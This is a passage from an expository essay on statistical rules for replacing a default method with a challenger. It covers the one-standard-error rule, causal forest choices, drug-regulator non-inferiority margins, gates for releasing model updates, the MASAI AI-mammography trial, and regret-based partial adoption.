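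Chen and Yang then tested the formula for a single model's score by simulation. In each setting they generated 100 datasets and compared the formula's average standard error with the actual spread of the cross-validation score. The ratio of the two should be 1, but it ranged from 0.23 to 2.3 across all settings and from about 0.3 to 1.5 with the common choice of ten folds. The formula was particularly unreliable with two folds, but they found no obvious pattern to the errors. A researcher who requires a margin of one standard error may therefore be requiring anywhere from about a third of the true standard error to one and a half times it, in addition to any difference between the paired and unpaired versions.

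### When the rule helps

An inaccurate standard error could still lead to good choices, so Chen and Yang also examined the models that the rule selects. They used the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. A larger penalty gives a simpler model with fewer predictors. In most of their simulations, the model with the lowest cross-validation error predicted better than the one the rule chose. On real data the gap was small. The lowest-error model did better in 52–57% of random splits of a dataset on Boston house prices, and in 56–59% of splits of a dataset on gene activity in rats.

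The rule did better at identifying the right predictors. When the correlation between predictors weakened with the distance between them, the rule was more likely to recover exactly the true set in most settings. When all the predictors were equally correlated, the two methods performed about the same. The rule did worse in some settings with noisy data and few or no irrelevant predictors, where a simpler model was likely to omit relevant ones.

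*Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (Patrick and Mueller, 2019) reports a similar advantage in a simulation based on a study of 442 diabetes patients. The true model had 15 of the 64 predictors. Ordinary cross-validation selected 20 to 24, while the rule selected about half as many and came close to the best the lasso could achieve in separating real predictors from false ones.

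The results are less favourable for yes-or-no outcomes. A Utrecht University thesis, *One standard error cross validation criterion for tuning a classification prediction model*, reports that the formula generally underestimated the standard error in models of these outcomes. The rule selected fewer of the true predictors and usually led to worse predictions, though it performed well when the predictors were correlated and their effects ranged from strong to weak.

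Given these findings, the case for the rule depends on which mistake does more harm. A biologist who will spend months investigating each gene on a list has good reason to want a short list. A hospital that only needs accurate forecasts has less reason to prefer the simple model, and most of this evidence suggests that choosing it would lose some accuracy.

### Simpler models are not always more stable

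Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, compared the rule with ordinary selection on 13 real datasets, using ten different splits into training and test data for each. For decision trees, the rule raised the average test error by 9.7%, though it lowered the error on 4 of the 13 datasets. The trees averaged 2.88 levels deep, compared with 4.94 under ordinary selection. For a regression method that limits the number of predictors, the rule raised test error by 4.6%.

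They also measured stability, meaning how much a model's errors change when the researcher removes one fold from the training data. The simpler models were less stable, by 12.4% for trees and 40.6% for regression. This may be because, when several predictors carry similar information, a model restricted to a few of them can pick different ones after a small change in the data. The result weakens the original argument for treating the simple model as the cautious choice, because a simpler model isn't reliably more stable.

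Cory-Wright and Gómez also tried a heavier burden of proof, a method by the statistician Jing Lei that picks the simplest model that a 5% test doesn't show to be worse than the others. It raised test error more, by about 21% for both trees and regression. Their own method adds a penalty for instability to each model's score and sets the size of the penalty with a further round of cross-validation. It lowered test error by 6.8% for trees and 5.6% for regression. In a simplified theoretical setting, they prove that this penalty helps when the signal is weak relative to the noise and hurts when the signal is strong.

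The one-standard-error rule can also fail when signals are weak. Bolouri (2026), in *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso*, simulated several sites that each fit a lasso to their own records and send only the coefficients to a central server, which averages them. Averaging leaves many small coefficients that should be zero, so the researcher removes those below a threshold. Bolouri compared choosing the threshold with the lowest validation error against choosing the one that keeps the fewest predictors while its error stays within one ordinary standard error of the lowest.

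In the baseline case, with 30 real predictors among 600, the rule raised the F1 score from 0.268 to 0.496 but increased prediction error by about 6%. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of selected predictors that are real with the share of real predictors that the model includes. The rule lowered the F1 score when the signal was weaker or when the same data were spread over ten sites. It produced a model with no predictors in 98% of the weak-signal simulations and 76% of the ten-site simulations, because the gain from adding real predictors did not exceed one standard error.

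### Honest and adaptive forests

*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) applies the paired version where the default is itself a serious method, and measures the regret directly. A *causal forest* estimates how a treatment's effect varies from person to person, for example which customers respond to a discount. Each of its many trees sorts people into groups and estimates the effect within each group.

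An *adaptive* forest uses the same data to form the groups and to estimate the effects. A group may look responsive partly by luck, and the same luck then exaggerates its estimated effect. An *honest* forest avoids this by using half of the data to form the groups and the other half to estimate the effects. But with less data for forming groups, it can miss real differences between people. Honest estimation is the default in two widely used software packages, grf and EconML.

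The argument for keeping the honest forest as the default depends on the strength of the signal, meaning the variation in treatment effects that the data can reveal relative to the noise in the outcomes. When the signal is weak, the honest forest tends to be more accurate, because an adaptive forest fits a good deal of noise. A weak signal also makes the comparison between the two forests unreliable. When the signal is strong, the adaptive forest tends to be better by enough to show clearly in the data. An inconclusive comparison therefore suggests that the signal may be weak, in which case the honest forest is the better choice. This reasoning does not require giving extra weight to harm from a wrong switch. Like a sceptical prior, it relies on a factual expectation about when the challenger is likely to be worse.

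Their rule is to switch to the adaptive forest only if its average error is lower by more than c paired standard errors. They set c = 1 by convention and don't claim that it is optimal. They note that there is no principled value for c, just as there is no principled reason for the 5% level in hypothesis testing, and that the best choice depends on how likely and how harmful each of the two mistakes is.

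#### The experiment

Measuring regret requires knowing the true effects, so the researchers used 7,500 datasets from a 2016 competition that combine real data from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes. They trained on 4,000 of the 4,802 observations in each dataset and tested on the rest. Treatment was assigned at random, with a 50% chance for each person.

The selection procedure could not use the true effects, because in practice nobody observes the same person both with and without treatment. Instead, it used twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one, which any user could compute. This number equals the true effect on average but is very noisy for any individual, so the comparison of two forests is noisy as well.

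Before comparing the forests, the researchers tested whether each could detect any variation in effects. In 496 datasets neither could, and they set those aside. If only one forest passed, they chose it, and if both passed, they applied the rule. They measured accuracy by the share of the true variation in effects that a forest captured. Regret is the shortfall from whichever forest was better in hindsight. The results for the remaining 7,004 datasets were:

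| Strategy | Mean regret | Share of wrong choices | Mean regret when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-standard-error selection | 0.0124 | 30.7% | 0.0405 |
| Always adaptive | 0.0136 | 25.2% | 0.0542 |
| Always honest | 0.0344 | 74.8% | 0.0460 |

Using the rule led to more wrong choices than always using the adaptive forest, but the mistakes were less serious. Mean regret was about 9% lower than with the adaptive forest and 64% lower than with the honest one. The researchers repeated the experiment with five new random assignments of treatment. The rule had the lowest mean regret each time, although its lead over the adaptive forest was statistically significant in only four of the five.

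The difference was clearer in the tail. Always using the adaptive forest gave lower regret than always using the honest one over most of the range, but its regret rose sharply beyond the 98th percentile. Choosing between the two forests kept most of the adaptive forest's advantage and avoided much of that rise.

#### How the cut-off changes the result

Hou and Fernández-Loría then varied c from 0 to 1.6, which is about the cut-off of a one-sided 5% test. Selection had lower mean regret than always using the honest forest over the whole range. It also had lower mean regret than always using the adaptive forest up to a c of about 1.2, beyond which the adaptive forest was better.

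On these datasets, mean regret and the share of wrong choices both rose with c, so the empirical success rule (c = 0) had the lowest mean regret of the cut-offs tested. A higher c made the losses from wrong choices smaller, but this improvement levelled off as c increased. A cut-off of 1 makes sense here for someone willing to accept slightly higher mean regret in exchange for protection against large losses.

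This result depends heavily on the mix of datasets. The adaptive forest was the better choice in about three-quarters of them and fell behind only in the tenth with the weakest signal. There, the honest forest matched its performance with about 7% less data, but with strong signals the honest forest needed up to 27% more. The 496 datasets that the researchers set aside also mostly had weak signals, where a cautious default should be most useful. In a field where most effects are weak, a higher cut-off might well reduce mean regret.

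Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend that software packages make the adaptive forest their default, even though their own rule falls back on the honest one. These positions are compatible because a user who will not compare the forests should choose the one that is usually better, while a user who has compared them and found no clear winner has learned that the signal may be weak. However, their theory supports the fallback better than their results on mean regret do. Mean regret kept falling as c approached zero, so a cut-off below zero, which would select the adaptive forest unless the honest one did better by some margin, might have done better still on these datasets.

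## Non-inferiority margins

A non-inferiority test tolerates a loss of up to the margin M, so its cut-off can be below zero. A challenger can then be adopted even if it did somewhat worse than the default in the data. Drug regulators have long accepted such tests, and some researchers now propose them for updates to AI models, where the default is the model already in service.

### Three gates

People often confuse the non-inferiority test with two looser rules. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) separate the three with a worked case in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. An updated model's true score is worse than the old model's by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The true loss is four times the margin the company has agreed to accept, so it should keep the old model.

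| Gate | Switch if | Lowest estimate that passes | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | X ≥ −M | −0.05 | 6.7% |
| No harm detected | X + 1.645s ≥ −M | −0.21 | 56% |
| Non-inferiority test | X − 1.645s ≥ −M | 0.11 | 0.08% |

Under the no-harm-detected gate, the company switches unless the data show a loss greater than M. Under the non-inferiority test, it switches only if the data show that the loss is smaller than M. Both rules use the same data and the same 5% level, but they treat uncertainty in opposite ways. If the company ran a smaller evaluation and the standard error doubled, it would release the bad update more often under either rule, but the rate under the no-harm-detected gate would already be very high:

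| Standard error s | Point estimate | No harm detected | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

If the company uses the no-harm-detected gate, a developer who wants an update released therefore has a reason to test it badly. With the non-inferiority test, a badly run evaluation usually leaves the old model in place.

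The non-inferiority test also blocks good updates. If the new model were exactly as good as the old one, the company would release it 13% of the time under this test, compared with 69% on the point estimate and 98% under the no-harm-detected gate.

### Many subgroups

An update can improve a model's average score while making it worse for some users, such as those who write in a particular language. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the gate to each subgroup and release the update only if it passes everywhere. In their simulation, the updated model was worse by 0.022 in one subgroup, just beyond a margin of 0.02, and better by 0.08 in all the others. Each subgroup had 512 paired observations. Over 20,000 trials, the company released the update this often:

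| Gate | 1 subgroup | 8 subgroups | 32 subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-harm-detected gate gets weaker as subgroups are added because the analyst corrects for multiple comparisons. Testing 32 subgroups for harm at the 5% level is likely to flag some good updates by chance, so she tests each subgroup at 5% divided by 32, which also makes real harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction. An update must pass in every subgroup, and a harmful update has at most a 5% chance of passing in a subgroup it harms, however many other subgroups there are.

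These release rates count every breach of the margin equally. In the 32-subgroup case, the breach is 0.002 and the update raises the average score across subgroups by 0.077. A company that cared only about the average would want to release the update, and would have large regret under the strict test. The simulation is evidence against the no-harm-detected gate only if the company has good reason to treat M as a firm limit for every group of users. The worked case is better evidence against that gate because the loss is four times the margin.

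Adding subgroups also makes it harder to approve a safe update. When the new model was better by 0.01 in every subgroup, the company released it in 96% of trials with one subgroup, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With four times as many observations per subgroup, all three figures rose to about 100%.

### The handwritten-digit experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tried the strict gate on real models. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, then continued training them on only the digits 0 to 4. The networks became worse at recognising the other digits, and average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the old and updated networks in various proportions, chose one blend using separate data, and tested whether its accuracy on any digit was more than 3 percentage points below the old network's.

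The blend failed in all five runs, so the old network stayed in place. In a follow-up, training continued on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy to 95.9%. The proposed blends failed again in all five runs.

The test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit. The researchers also used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a valid but very wide confidence bound for any scores within a known range. With 36 images, the bound lies about 41 percentage points below the observed difference. To pass, a new network would have had to beat the old one by about 38 points on every digit. That is impossible when the old one is more than 90% accurate, so the rule effectively never allowed a switch. Even if the two networks scored the same, the bound would clear the margin only with about 6,658 images per digit, and the whole dataset has 1,797 images.

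A less conservative bound would have required fewer images. If the two networks disagreed on 4% of images and were equally accurate, the bound would reach −3 points under the normal model with about 120 images per digit. That is still more than three times as many as the researchers had.

Keeping the old network lost little accuracy here, since the chosen blends were more accurate than the old networks by only about 0.2 points on average in the original runs and 0.7 points in the follow-up. The loss would be larger where updates bring bigger improvements and test data are equally scarce.

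### How drug regulators set margins

Drug regulators have the most experience with choosing M. Researchers usually test a new drug against a placebo, but this would be unethical if an existing drug already prevents deaths. They compare the new drug with the existing one instead. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that the main purpose is to show that the new drug works at all, and it defines two margins:

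- M1 is the entire effect that the existing drug is assumed to have over a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by less than M1 is better than nothing.
- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would find acceptable. It can't exceed M1.

The FDA's review of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, followed these steps. Statisticians pooled the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase, the existing drug, and found that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. They set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Doctors judged that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial then ruled out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

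Trials with cardiovascular outcomes now usually set the margin to preserve half of the standard treatment's effect. Antibiotics tend to have much larger effects, and trials of new ones commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points.

M1 is an estimate that better data could correct, while M2 is a value judgement. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, commented on an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance and asked the agency to require only M1, because the choice of M2 was subjective and often poorly understood. But requiring only M1 would also be a value judgement, because it would let patients lose almost all of the existing drug's benefit. The FDA kept both margins, treating M1 as strict and M2 as more flexible. For example, it might accept a trial that ruled out a loss of more than 52% of the effect when the target was 50%.

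#### Whether the old effect still holds

A trial without a placebo group cannot show whether the existing drug worked in that trial, so regulators have to assume that it had the same effect as in the earlier trials. They call this the *constancy assumption*.

Suppose that in earlier trials treatment failed in 80% of patients on a placebo and 60% of those on the existing drug, an effect of 20 percentage points. General care has since improved, and the rates are now 20% and 15%, an effect of 5 points. If researchers still used a margin of 20 points, they could approve a drug that was worse than no treatment. A margin based on the ratio of the failure rates would be safer, because that ratio is three-quarters in both periods. Mortality among heart attack patients on a placebo did decline over the years of the streptokinase trials, and the FDA used relative death rates for later drugs of this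 type.

If patients skip doses or researchers record outcomes badly, the two drugs look more alike, which makes it easier to pass a non-inferiority test but usually harder to show superiority. For conditions such as depression, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, so a trial that finds two drugs similar may be uninformative.

Regulators allow for some of this doubt by using two confidence intervals, one from the old trials to set M1 and one from the new trial to compare the drugs. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives an example in which the existing drug's effect has a 95% interval of 10 to 16, so M1 is 10 and a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of the effect. If the new trial has a standard error of 1.5 and the researchers use M1 itself as the margin, the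 two intervals together require the new drug's estimated effect over a placebo to be at least 5.9. A single 2.5% test on the combined data would require 4.2. If the constancy assumption is right, the two-interval method amounts to a 0.3% test. The extra strictness gives some protection if the assumption is wrong, although the agency warns that it may not be enough.

### How the cut-off depends on the size of the trial

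At the 2.5% level, the lowest estimate that passes a non-inferiority test is

1.96 × s − M.

The hospital's margin was 1 missed case per 10,000 patients. If it had run larger or smaller trials with the same margin, the rule would have been:

| Patients in the trial | Standard error s | Switch if X exceeds | Cut-off t | Implied harm weight K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.0 | 2.92 | 1.46 | 58 |
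| 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 14 |
| 1,250,000 | 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.54 | about 1/4 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.2 | −0.61 | −3.04 | about 1/14,000 |

With 200,000 patients, the test is almost the same as the one-standard-error rule. With 1.25 million, a new check that missed slightly more cases than the old one would pass. With 5 million, the hospital could have strong evidence that the new check was worse and still adopt it. For example, if the estimate were −0.5, the 95% interval would run from −0.89 to −0.11, which excludes zero but stays above −1. The FDA includes such a case in its examples of possible trial results and notes that a drug can meet the standard while being inferior to the existing one.

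This outcome can be reasonable for a drug regulator, because approval adds a treatment and doctors can still prescribe the better one. But if a hospital replaces its old check, patients lose access to it. Meeting M1 shows only that the new method is better than nothing, so it doesn't justify a replacement.

Someone using the test to choose between two methods has no reason to lower the harm weight from 58 to 1/14,000, as in the last column, just because the trial was larger. A fixed margin makes sense only if the new method has some advantage that X doesn't measure.

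### The margin as the price of another benefit

Suppose that the new check is faster, and that the staff time it saves would let nurses prevent b other errors per 10,000 patients. The hospital then cares about Δ + b. Its best estimate of this total is X + b, with the same standard error, and the rules from the earlier sections apply to the total. The hospital should switch if

X > t × s − b.

If M equals b, this is a non-inferiority test with t = 1.96. The harm weight is then 280 regardless of the trial's size, as it is for any 2.5% test. The test seems lenient towards a worse check only if the saved time is not counted as a benefit.

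By the same calculation, a hospital that weighs both errors equally should set t = 0 and switch if X > −M, which is the point-estimate gate. The no-harm-detected gate at the 2.5% level has t = −1.96, which suits only someone who considers a missed improvement 280 times as bad as a wrong switch. For a committee with K = 3, the cut-off would be 0.41 × s − M.

So a margin can be defended as the amount of one benefit that people would give up to get another. But this argument holds only if certain conditions are met, and regulators disagree about the first condition.

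The FDA allows a wider M2 if the new drug causes fewer serious side effects or has another advantage that warrants it. The European Medicines Agency does not let companies justify a wider margin with an advantage they only assume when planning the trial. It recommends that they first show that the drug works and then test the claimed advantage as a separate outcome. If the trial demonstrates the advantage, the agency accepts a modest loss of effectiveness when it weighs the final results. The European position better fits the idea of trading some effectiveness for another benefit, because a company could otherwise get a wider margin by promising a benefit that never appears.

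The size of the margin should also depend on the value of the benefit. In practice, it often depends on how many patients researchers can recruit. The FDA says large cardiovascular trials rarely require a new drug to preserve more than half of the existing drug's effect, even where doctors might reasonably want more, because the trials would become too large to run. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin that a trial can achieve. It also objects to setting M2 as a fraction of the existing drug's effect without considering what the loss would mean for patients. If the existing drug is very effective, half of its effect may be a lot to lose.

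Hospitals that set margins by feasibility would accept the largest losses where their evidence was weakest. If the hospital had only 50,000 patients, it would need a margin of about 3.9 cases per 10,000 to give an equally good check a 50% chance of passing, although the value of staff time would be the same.

The people who bear the loss may not receive the benefit. If a hospital spends the time it saves on other patients, the loss and the gain are at least both in health. If it cuts its budget instead, the hospital saves money while patients bear the loss through missed errors, and a margin agreed by administrators alone would hide that transfer. The hospital should also measure the loss against the original method, since successive switches, each within its margin, can add up to a large loss.

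### AI-supported mammography

The MASAI trial tested a challenger with the obvious separate benefit of needing fewer readings by radiologists, who are scarce. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the alternative in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

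Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a comparison group. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the comparison group.

The main question was whether the AI-supported method would miss more cancers. The researchers counted *interval cancers*, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They set the margin in advance at a 20% higher rate and calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026), gives the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.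 The upper end was below the margin of 1.20, so the method passed.

AI-supported screening passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If there had been 84 in the AI group, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21 and the method would have failed, despite still having fewer interval cancers than double reading.

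On the absolute scale, the calculation follows the formula above. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a 95% interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer. So X = 0.21 and s = 0.25. A fifth of 1.76 is 0.35, so M = 0.35, and the lowest passing estimate is 1.96 × 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.14. In other words, the AI-supported method had to look better than double reading to qualify as not much worse. The different rules lead to different decisions:

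| Rule | Estimate needed, per 1,000 women | Decision at X = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| No harm detected, M = 0.35 | −0.84 | Switch |
| Point estimate, M = 0.35 | −0.35 | Switch |
| Empirical success | 0 | Switch |
| Non-inferiority test, M = 0.35 | 0.14 | Switch |
| One-standard-error rule | 0.25 | Keep double reading |
| One-sided test at 5% | 0.41 | Keep double reading |

Someone who chose to keep double reading given this evidence, and who placed no value on radiologists' time, would be weighing the harm from a wrong switch at least 10 times as heavily as a missed improvement.

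In the trial, the AI-supported method saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, and the margin allowed up to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000. At that limit, a screening programme would accept one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. Of the 16 radiologists in the trial, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so 2,600 readings is at most about half a year's screen reading for one of them. Whether the exchange is fair depends on what radiologists would do with the time. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and many people would probably refuse the exchange if the only gain were lower salary costs. It is easier to defend if the radiologists would otherwise be unable to examine women with symptoms.

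The margin should also be smaller than the number of interval cancers that the second reader prevents, which corresponds to the FDA's M1. If the second reader prevented fewer than 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000, a programme could drop that reader without using AI, save about as much work, and still be within the margin.

The argument for accepting a small loss in exchange for other benefits mattered less in this trial than the design suggests, because the other outcomes favoured the AI-supported method. Hernström and colleagues found that screening detected 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, with nearly the same rate of false positives. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Extra detection can include cancers that would never have caused harm, but most of the increase was in invasive cancers, and detection of the lowest-grade non-invasive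 cancers did not rise.

The same trial shows how easily a non-significant difference can be confused with evidence of non-inferiority. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers presented this as evidence that detection had not declined. Failing to find a decline would be weak evidence alone, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two detection rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, so the data came close to ruling out any decline. The result would have passed a non-inferiority test with a small margin.

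Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. The evidence is less direct for other countries. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and that it did not assess cost-effectiveness. The justification for the margin also depends on the default. Radiologists in the AI group made about 1.15 readings per woman, so a programme that already uses a single reader would have more work after the switch, without the reduction in workload that justified the margin in Sweden.

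## Tail regret and partial adoption

A screening programme that adopts AI-supported reading makes that decision once. If luck made a worse method look better in the trial, the programme loses the full difference in performance between the two methods, even if its rule has low mean regret. Someone facing a single large decision may therefore want to know how much they could lose under each rule after an unlucky trial.

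### The 95th percentile of regret

Under an all-or-nothing rule, regret is either zero or the full effect, so its 95th percentile is the full effect if the hospital errs in more than 5% of trials and zero if it errs less often. The worst-case 95th percentile is the largest effect at which the hospital still errs 5% of the time.

Suppose the new check is better by Δ. The hospital wrongly keeps the old one if X is below t × s. In the unluckiest 5% of trials, X is at least 1.645 standard errors below Δ, so the hospital errs in all of them if Δ − 1.645s is below t × s. The largest improvement it can miss in this way is

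(1.645 + t) × s.

If the new check is worse, the unluckiest 5% of trials put X at least 1.645 standard errors above the true effect. By the same steps, the largest harm the hospital can adopt is

(1.645 − t) × s,

which falls to zero once t reaches 1.645. With s = 1, in cases per 10,000 patients:

| Cut-off t | Worst 95th percentile, missed improvement | Worst 95th percentile, wrong switch | Sum |
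|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 2.645 | 0.645 | 3.29 |
| 1.645 | 3.29 | 0 | 3.29 |
| 1.96 | 3.605 | 0 | 3.605 |

Raising the cut-off up to 1.645 reduces tail regret from harmful switches and increases tail regret from missed improvements by the same amount. Raising it further only increases the regret from missed improvements. Tail regret is also large compared with mean regret. Under the empirical success rule, the worst-case 95th percentile of regret is about ten times the worst-case mean regret of 0.17.

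A hospital that counts wrong-switch regret K times would choose the cut-off at which K × (1.645 − t) equals 1.645 + t, or

t = 1.645 × (K − 1)/(K + 1).

This gives 0.82 for K = 3 and 1.48 for K = 19, and it reaches 1.645 only when K is infinite.

The table does supply one argument for the 5% test. Its cut-off is the lowest at which the 95th percentile of the harm from switching is zero, whatever the true effect. A hospital that judged rules by their worst-case mean loss would never switch. If it judged them by the 95th percentile of loss instead, the 5% test would score as well as never switching and would still let the hospital adopt checks that did very well. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, suggest that this may make judging losses by percentiles more palatable.

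Harm is still possible despite the zero in the table. In 2% of trials, a hospital using the 5% test would adopt a check that misses 0.41 more cases. At the 99th percentile, where 2.326 replaces 1.645 in the formulas, the test's worst wrong-switch regret is 0.68.

The choice of percentile can change which cut-off looks best. In their 2014 draft, Manski and Tetenov note that the FDA accepts a 5% chance of a wrong switch and a 20% chance of a missed improvement. An agency that tolerates a 20% error rate might look at the 80th percentile of regret, and would then have no reason to hold the chance of a wrong switch down to 5%. At that percentile, lowering the cut-off from 1.645 to 0.84 leaves the worst wrong-switch regret at zero and cuts the worst missed improvement from 2.49 standard errors to 1.68. Percentiles below the median give absurd results. For example, a hospital that chose by coin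 toss would have zero regret at the 40th percentile, because it would err half the time.

No rule brings both columns to zero if the true effect can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the data then barely distinguish a slightly better check from a slightly worse one. Manski and Tetenov prove this, and also show that a rule can sometimes bring both to zero when there is a gap between the good and bad possibilities. If the hospital knew that the new check was either at least 2 cases better or at least 2 cases worse, the empirical success rule would lead it to the wrong choice in at most 2.3% of trials, so its 95th percentile of regret would be zero in both columns.

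### Adopting the challenger for a fraction of cases

A hospital with many wards can install the new check in only half of them. It then loses at most half of the effect, either by missing half of the benefit if the check helps or by suffering half of the damage if it does harm.

Mean regret gives no credit for this. Suppose the new check is either better or worse by the same amount, a, and the probability that it is better is p. If the hospital adopts it for a fraction f of patients, its expected regret is

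a × [p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f].

This is a straight line in f, so the best choice is always one of the ends, everyone or no one. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, square the regret before averaging it. The resulting *mean square regret* equals the square of mean regret plus the variance of regret, so it penalises rules whose results depend heavily on luck. Half of a loss then counts only a quarter as much as the whole loss. In the example, the expected squared regret is

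a² × [p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²],

which is smallest when f = p. If the new check has a 70% chance of being better, it should go to 70% of patients.

By the same reasoning, some hedging is better than none. If the hospital moves a tenth of its patients to the method it did not choose, it gives up 10% of the effect when its choice was right, which adds 1% of the squared loss it would incur by giving every patient the worse method. When its choice was wrong, the squared loss falls by 19%. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu prove that if the possible effects are bounded, splitting of this kind dominates any cut-off rule under mean square regret. If the true effect is within one standard error of zero, the hospital errs at least 16% of the time under the empirical success rule, so moving a tenth of its patients lowers mean square regret wherever the effect lies in that range.

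To turn this into a rule, they look for the fraction that minimises worst-case mean square regret. It is

f = exp(2.46 × X/s) / (1 + exp(2.46 × X/s)).

The number 2.46 is twice 1.23. In the hardest situation for the decision-maker, the true effect is equally likely to be 1.23 standard errors above or below zero, and f is the probability, after seeing the data, that it is above. For someone who thought every effect size equally likely before the trial, the table's third column gives the probability that the challenger is better, and the last column gives the fraction that minimises expected squared regret. That fraction is further from one half than the probability in the third column because squaring regret gives large effects more weight.

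| Estimate, in standard errors | Worst-case rule: fraction adopted | Probability that the challenger is better | Fraction adopted under those beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.52 | 78% | 70% | 84% |
| 0.84 | 89% | 80% | 94% |
| 1.28 | 96% | 90% | 98.5% |
| 1.645 | 98% | 95% | 99.6% |

The hospital's estimate of 1.2 standard errors gives a fraction of 95%, so with 20 wards it would put the new check in 19.

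The rule of Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu prevents abrupt reversals when the evidence is close to balanced. Suppose a treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures, a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and the default is worth zero. The empirical success rule gives everyone the treatment, but would give it to no one if one success had been a failure. Their rule gives it to 54% in the first case and 46% in the second.

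#### What splitting costs and what it protects

The main example in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* is a single observation from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the challenger is better than the default by one standard error.

| | Empirical success | Splitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.365 | 0.270 |
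| Mean square regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Chance of losing more than 95% of the effect | 16% | 1.4% |

Mean regret rises by about a third, but near-total regret becomes rare. The 95th percentile falls only from 1 to 0.83, because a trial that clearly favors the worse method still leads to a bad split.

The improvement is larger in the worst case. The worst 95th percentile of regret is about 0.91 standard errors on each side under the splitting rule, compared with 1.645 under the empirical success rule. The sum of the two sides falls from 3.29 to 1.82, which no change in the cut-off can achieve, but worst-case mean regret rises from 0.17 to about 0.21.

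Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu also express the differences as sample sizes. To match their rule's worst-case mean square regret, a hospital would need nearly 40% more patients with the empirical success rule and about 12 times as many with the 5% test. For a trial of 200,000 patients under their rule, the equivalents are about 276,000 and 2.4 million.

These comparisons favour splitting partly because they use squared regret, the criterion that the splitting rule was built to minimise. Squaring is a choice, and the harm to each patient who loses out does not grow with the number of others who lose out. Squaring makes most sense for a decision that is large and rarely repeated. If a hospital chain made 100 separate decisions like the one in the example, the empirical success rule would lose 15.9 in total on average and about 22 at the 95th percentile. The splitting rule would lose 20.9 on average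 and about 25 at the 95th percentile. Luck averages out over many independent decisions, so the rule with the lower mean loss also does better in the tail.

The splitting rule also treats the default and the challenger alike, so it contains no burden of proof. A cautious hospital can add one by counting the squared loss from a wrong switch K times. If it started by assuming the formula's two equally likely effects, the best fraction would be p/(p + K × (1 − p)). At the hospital's estimate of p = 95%, that fraction is 86% for K = 3, 50% for K = 19 and 16% for K = 102. The 5% test implies K = 102, and a hospital with that harm weight would still put the new check in about three of its 20 wards, whereas under the test it would put the check in none.

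### Splitting when the data cannot settle the question

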